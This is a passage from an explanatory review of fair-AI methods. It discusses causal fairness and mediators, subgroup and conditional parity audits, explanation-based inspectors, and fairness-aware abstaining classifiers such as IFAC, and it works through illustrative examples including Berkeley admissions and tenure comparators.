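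It can also be hard to tell a mediator from a confounder. The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. About 44% of male and 30% of female applicants to the six largest departments got in, calculated from the figures in *pattern classification revisited* (2019). But four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

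In this case, an applicant's sex may influence which department they choose, but not the reverse, so the department is a mediator. Under the rule of Ruggieri and colleagues, the university should therefore correct the overall gap, even though people often use this case to show that such a gap can mislead. Many people would disagree with a correction if applicants chose freely, but would be more sympathetic to it if schools or advisers had steered women away from some subjects. The admissions table does not show which happened.

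State of residence in the census experiment raises the same problem. Ruggieri and colleagues treat it as a confounder, but race may affect where people live, for example through discrimination in housing. State would then be partly a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

### What causal methods require

Ruggieri and colleagues concede that experts may disagree about the causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which. They also acknowledge that programs can infer a graph from data only under assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that the data include all the relevant causes, and that sometimes no amount of observational data is enough to calculate the causal metric. Rahmattalabi and Xiang add that small errors in the graph can considerably change the conclusion about fairness.

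A correction can also make later analysis harder. Many programs that infer causal graphs rely on the assumption that when two variables are unrelated in the data, it is not because causal effects cancel out. A correction that closes the national gap can create such a cancellation, so an outside auditor who studies the corrected decisions may infer the wrong graph.

Some critics also doubt that race can be a cause in the required sense. The ACE measures how outcomes would change if a person's race were different and everything that race does not affect stayed the same. But race is bound up with family, neighbourhood and history, so it is unclear what this imagined change involves. Rahmattalabi and Xiang suggest studying perceived race instead. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, changed the names on résumés and measured how employers responded. This intervention is clear because an employer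 sees one name or the other at a particular moment.

This makes the causal claim easier to test but narrows it. A résumé study can detect discrimination by the employer who reads the résumé, but not the effect of race on the education listed in it. The analyst must also choose carefully which moment to study. If interviewers give women unfairly low scores and the company then hires strictly by score, comparing men and women with equal scores will show no discrimination.

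### Checking smaller groups without a causal graph

An auditor can also compare groups within each state or income level without deciding what causes what. In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) study conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions among people who share a chosen characteristic. In their invented example, a lender approves 50% of men and 50% of women overall, but approves men more often at every income level: 80% of men and 60% of women with high incomes, 60% and 40% with medium incomes, and 40% and 20% with low incomes. The overall rates match only because most of the women have high incomes and most of the men have low ones.

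The usual remedy is to correct each level separately, but this works poorly when there are many levels with little data in each. Ghassemi and colleagues instead train one model on all the data, with a penalty for gaps within levels. In their experiments, this generally gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than other methods. Someone still has to choose the characteristic, which raises the question of legitimacy again.

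Subgroup fairness, a definition by Kearns and colleagues that Ferrara examines, covers many combinations of characteristics at once. The auditor compares each subgroup's acceptance rate with everyone else's, multiplies the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, and requires the result to stay below a limit. This needs no causal graph, but it measures something different from the ACE. In the bottom row of the table, group 1 in state A has an acceptance rate of 50%, the same as everyone else combined. Its subgroup gap is therefore zero, although its rate is 40 points below that of group 0 in the same state. The weighting also makes a 40-point gap for 1% of the population count for less than a one-point gap for half of it.

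Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends calibration to many overlapping groups. For example, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% in each group should be positive cases. Checking for this can show that a score is unreliable for one group even when it looks reliable overall. But, as with COMPAS, calibrated scores can still produce unequal error rates across groups, so a multicalibrated system can have a large EOP.

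Totals can also mislead with language models. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models, released in 2023 and 2024, to avoid gender bias. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. Half of the questions gave too little information for an answer, so the correct choice was an option such as "unknown". Overall accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models. But on the questions with too little information, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, also became worse on sexual orientation and disability.

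Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, but the two are only loosely similar. In Simpson's paradox, an overall association vanishes or reverses within every subgroup. Here, larger gains on the questions with enough information outweighed the losses. One model, Mistral 7B, also improved partly because it gave more answers in the required format. The results still support separate reporting, because a developer who saw only the totals would have missed the decline.

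Dividing the data more finely eventually leaves groups too small to test for unfairness. Ferrara calculates how large a group must be before a statistical test can find that a system disadvantages it. If the system rejects half of the population, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, and at that size the system must reject all of them.

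## What do the authors propose, and how has it fared?

Ruggieri and colleagues propose looking beyond numerical measures to the people affected, wider engineering practices, explanations and human reviewers. They describe these remedies in about a page and test none of them. Most of the evidence comes from later work, some of it by the same researchers. They have also returned to the causal question of whom to compare with whom.

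### Involving the people affected

The designers of a system, its users and the people it judges are unlikely to want the same kind of fairness. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that all three groups should take part in the design, and that designers should use qualitative information and feedback from real use. They give the example of a 2022 project in which Scott and colleagues took this approach to software for public employment services, the agencies that help people find work.

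Suppose such an agency uses a model to predict who will find a job soon, and gives training places to those with middling chances. A metric can show whether the model is wrong more often about women than about men. But a 58-year-old jobseeker with a low score may object to the policy itself, because the people who most need training do not get it. She can influence that policy only if someone asks her before the agency decides on it. Designers who follow the advice of Ruggieri and colleagues will learn of such conflicts, but the paper does not explain how to choose the participants or resolve their disagreements.

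Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked why computer scientists do so little work of this kind. They interviewed ten senior researchers on fair AI in Europe, most of them involved in an EU-funded project on interdisciplinary methods. The researchers engaged with social questions to some extent, but time pressure and the need to write proposals, secure money and staff, publish papers and obtain data limited how far they could go beyond what their discipline expects. Funders and other outside bodies increasingly favour socially oriented research, but it was often unclear what that research should involve.

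Fahimi and colleagues conclude that the gap between computer science and its critics is partly organisational. They describe an imaginary doctoral student who wants to test explanations on real users. The student needs training, participants, recording equipment and an expert host, and a supervisor with too little time could end the project. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these obstacles are. But most of the interviewees belonged to a project meant to be interdisciplinary, and they noticed that computer science still dominated its results. Researchers without funding for interdisciplinary work probably find participation harder.

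### Trustworthy AI

Ruggieri and colleagues want developers to combine fair-AI with the practices known as trustworthy AI. They list human agency and oversight, accountability, explainability, robustness and safety, privacy, diversity, reproducibility, and societal and environmental well-being.

Most of these are goals, so a developer cannot work from the list alone. Reproducibility comes closest to a task, since she can publish her code and record which data she used. Accountability leaves open who must answer to whom. Even the law can be vague. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but gives little detail on how it should take place.

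The goals can also conflict. One way to protect privacy is to add random noise to published statistics, so that nobody can work out an individual's data. This noise does the most damage to fairness checks on small groups, because an error of five people hardly matters in a count of 1,000 but can ruin a count of 20. Ruggieri and colleagues acknowledge this tension between fairness and privacy and cite surveys of it, but they do not say which should take priority. Their list is a useful reminder of what a fairness score leaves out, but a developer who needs procedures would have to turn to more detailed guidance, such as the standards and risk framework from IEEE, ISO and the US standards agency NIST that they mention in their introduction.

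### Explanations

Ruggieri and colleagues see "a large potential" in explainable AI, the methods that show why a model reached a decision. They suggest that analysts can use these methods to measure how much the sensitive feature influences a model, that explanations may lead users to trust the system more and think it fairer, and that explanations of single decisions can help identify the reasons for discrimination.

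Two of the five authors, State and Ruggieri, soon showed that the first use can fail in its simplest form. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model's decisions can depend on a sensitive feature even when the explanation gives that feature no importance. This happens when the model uses a proxy for the feature, as in redlining.

Mougan and colleagues therefore examine the contributions of all the other features together. They use Shapley values, which split the difference between a person's score and the average score into a share for each feature. A feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added to every possible combination of the others. They then train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from these shares. If it does better than chance on new data, they conclude that the first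 model treats the groups unequally.

Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on experience and a test, and the average score is 50. Every man gains 10 points for experience and loses 10 for the test, and the reverse is true for every woman. Everyone scores 50, so the decisions satisfy independence. But the inspector can separate the men from the women perfectly, because their scores have different explanations.

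Mougan and colleagues prove that equal treatment in their sense guarantees independence. A score is the average plus the sum of the shares, so if the shares contain no information about a person's group, neither does the score. Independence can still hold without equal treatment, a gap they call Yule's effect. The resemblance to Yule's effect is loose, because here the differences cancel out between features, not between subpopulations.

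They tested the inspector on the census income data. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing would score 0.5. With simple linear models, the AUC was about 0.74 for distinguishing white people from those of "other" race. In their main experiment, an inspector given the explanations did better than one given only the predictions, and in some cases it found a difference that the predictions did not reveal. Education was a strong proxy for race. The method has the advantage of not needing the ground truth, which is often missing.

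But "equal treatment" is a misleading name for what it tests. Mougan and colleagues give the example of reviewers who judge conference papers from Germany and the United Kingdom without knowing where they come from. If the reviewers go by quality alone and the British papers are better on average, quality adds more to the British scores. The inspector can then guess the country, so the review fails the test even though the reviewers applied the same standard to everyone. An inspector that beats chance proves that features contribute differently to the two groups' scores, which may come from differences between the applicants. Ferrara, who reprints the paper in his thesis, overstates this when he writes that such an inspector "proves that the model is treating groups differently". Because the test is stricter than independence, it also conflicts with separation, as independence does, when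 one group has more qualified people.

The other uses of explanations have also been questioned. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles and identified seven typical claims about how explanations bring fairness. These claims cover all three uses that Ruggieri and colleagues suggest. The survey found that such claims were often vague, lacked a stated moral basis or went beyond what the methods can do.

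The claim about users' perceptions is the weakest, because a system can seem fair without being fair. Deck and colleagues cite work in which people judged a system less fair once explanations helped them understand its bias. That is a good result, but a company that wanted only to increase trust would count it as a failure. They also cite a warning that misleading explanations could be used for fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that explanations can themselves be a source of bias, and that an explanation produced afterwards, without access to the model's internals, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

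Deck and colleagues still regard explanations as one useful tool among many. They ask anyone who claims that explanations benefit fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who gains. The inspector does well on most of these points because it is a defined method for a defined property, and an auditor can use it to find which features to investigate.

### Letting the system abstain

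The reject option lets a model abstain on some cases and pass them to a human, who may have information the model lacks. Ruggieri and colleagues called this an underdeveloped research area in fairness. A designer usually sets a coverage, the share of cases the model must decide itself. With a coverage of 80%, the model refers the 20% of cases in which it is least confident to a human. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the cases the model decides, but it leaves more cases for people to decide.

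Abstaining can widen the gap between groups even when it reduces errors overall, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides them all | 100 (12.5%) | 50 (25%) | 150 (15%) |
| Cases passed to a human | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Errors avoided by passing them on | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Cases the model still decides | 640 | 160 | 800 |
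| Errors among those | 32 (5%) | 40 (25%) | 72 (9%) |

The model abstains on a fifth of the cases in each group. In group A, low confidence is a good sign of an error, and the cases it abstains on include 68 of its 100 errors. In group B, its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its abstentions are effectively random. Among the remaining cases, the gap in error rates is 20 points, up from 12.5 before the model abstained. Ruggieri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that standard methods of abstaining can have this effect, and they call for methods that reject unfair predictions as well as uncertain ones.

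Lenders and colleagues, who include Pugnana, one of the five authors, built such a method. Their system, called IFAC, first looks for subgroups at risk. If a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of other people with that degree, it marks the first group. For each person in a marked group, IFAC then finds the ten most similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a good outcome is more than 30 percentage points higher in the favoured group, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. What it does next depends on the model's confidence:

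| | Model is certain | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction seems fair | Keep it | Pass it to a human |
| Prediction seems unfair | Pass it to a human | Reverse it |

Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on the census income data, with the models deciding 80% of cases. One of their base models, a random forest, was 78% accurate when it decided every case. Ordinary abstention raised this to 83%, and IFAC to 80%. But ordinary abstention also widened the gap between white men and Black women in the share of high earners the model missed, to 40 percentage points. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was 20 points. On a dataset of criminal cases from Wisconsin, IFAC was about as accurate as ordinary abstention and also reduced the gaps, though by less.

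On the income data, IFAC halved the gap and lowered accuracy by about three points. These figures cover only the cases that the system decided, including the predictions it reversed without human review. Part of the improvement therefore comes from automatic correction and not from abstaining. Lenders and colleagues reverse these predictions because they reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong, which may be true.

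Abstention has since spread to other tasks. Ferrara devotes a thesis chapter to ranking systems that abstain from some comparisons, and treats abstention under uncertainty as a safeguard for systems in use.

### Is the human fairer?

The benefit of abstaining depends on how accurately the reviewer decides the cases passed on. In the table above, if the reviewer gets 25% of those cases wrong for group A and 40% for group B, the total error rate, including the model's own errors, is 9% for group A and 28% for group B. Group B is then worse off than when the model decided every case, which gave it an error rate of 25%. If the reviewer made no mistakes, group B's error rate would fall to 20%, but group A's would fall to 4%.

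Reviewers may well share the biases in the data, since a model trained on past decisions learns from people like them. Lenders and colleagues hope that explanations will help. They describe two Black women in their thirties who work in management and are both predicted to have a low income. IFAC compares the first woman with white men, many of whom have more education and work longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. The men compared with the second woman match her in education and hours, so a reviewer might overrule it.

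These examples show how a careful reviewer could reason. Lenders and colleagues did not test what real reviewers do, and they say user studies are still needed. In *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC* (July 2025), Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti presented a screen on which a reviewer can inspect such cases. One case is a married woman in her fifties who works in medical services. Her discrimination score is 0.8, which means the share of high earners is 80 percentage points higher among similar white men than among similar people from other groups. But each side has only five people, so a single person changes the score by 0.2, and some of the men differ from her in age and occupation. The screen is a prototype for one dataset, and reviewers cannot yet use it to change a decision.

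### Choosing whom to compare

IFAC's check depends on who counts as similar, a question that also arises in discrimination claims. There, a court or analyst compares the complainant with another person, real or imagined, called the comparator. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparator.

In their example, a university grants tenure solely on the number of publications. Clara and Mike each have 12 papers and neither gets tenure, so comparing them suggests no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers shows that motherhood reduces women's publications more than fatherhood reduces men's. Vincent has 18 papers and has tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, he may be the better comparison, and her claim of discrimination looks much stronger.

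Mike is a *ceteris paribus* comparator, the standard kind, who matches the complainant in everything except the protected characteristic. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, whose record is also adjusted for the effects of that characteristic on hers. An analyst can calculate this second kind of comparator from a causal model. Suppose the model gives each academic a personal level of output and subtracts six papers for mothers. Clara's 12 papers then imply a personal level of 18. If the analyst changes her gender in the model and keeps that level, the result is a man with 18 papers.

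One comparison could be chance, so the analyst needs many. Situation testing, the standard method, compares people like Clara with people like Mike. Counterfactual situation testing, which Álvarez develops in his thesis, compares people like Clara with people like Vincent. If 10% of both women and men with about 12 papers get tenure, but 80% of men with about 18 do, the standard method finds no gap and the counterfactual method finds a gap of 70 percentage points.

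The idea is a response to a critique by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who holds that race is too bound up with the rest of a person's life to vary on its own. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept this as an objection to the standard comparator but reject her wider suspicion of causal models. They do not claim that either comparator is simply right. They write that any definition of similarity is a moral judgement, so nobody can present such a test as unbiased.

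The later paper is more cautious than *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, which counts any gap that passes through a mediator as unfair. Publications are a mediator here, because gender affects them through parenthood and they affect tenure. That effect is part of the possible discrimination in a comparison with Vincent, but not in one with Mike. According to the later paper, whoever chooses between the two comparisons has to defend that choice.

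Choosing a comparator also requires an estimate of how many papers motherhood prevented Clara from publishing. If the estimate is three instead of six, her comparator would have 15 papers, and he might not have tenure. Research on mothers gives an average, which may be wrong for her. Even a strong comparison would only create a presumption of discrimination, and the university could still try to justify its rule.

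IFAC uses standard situation testing, so it would compare Clara with men like Mike. It would not flag her rejection as unfair, and a reviewer would see her case only if the model was uncertain about it.
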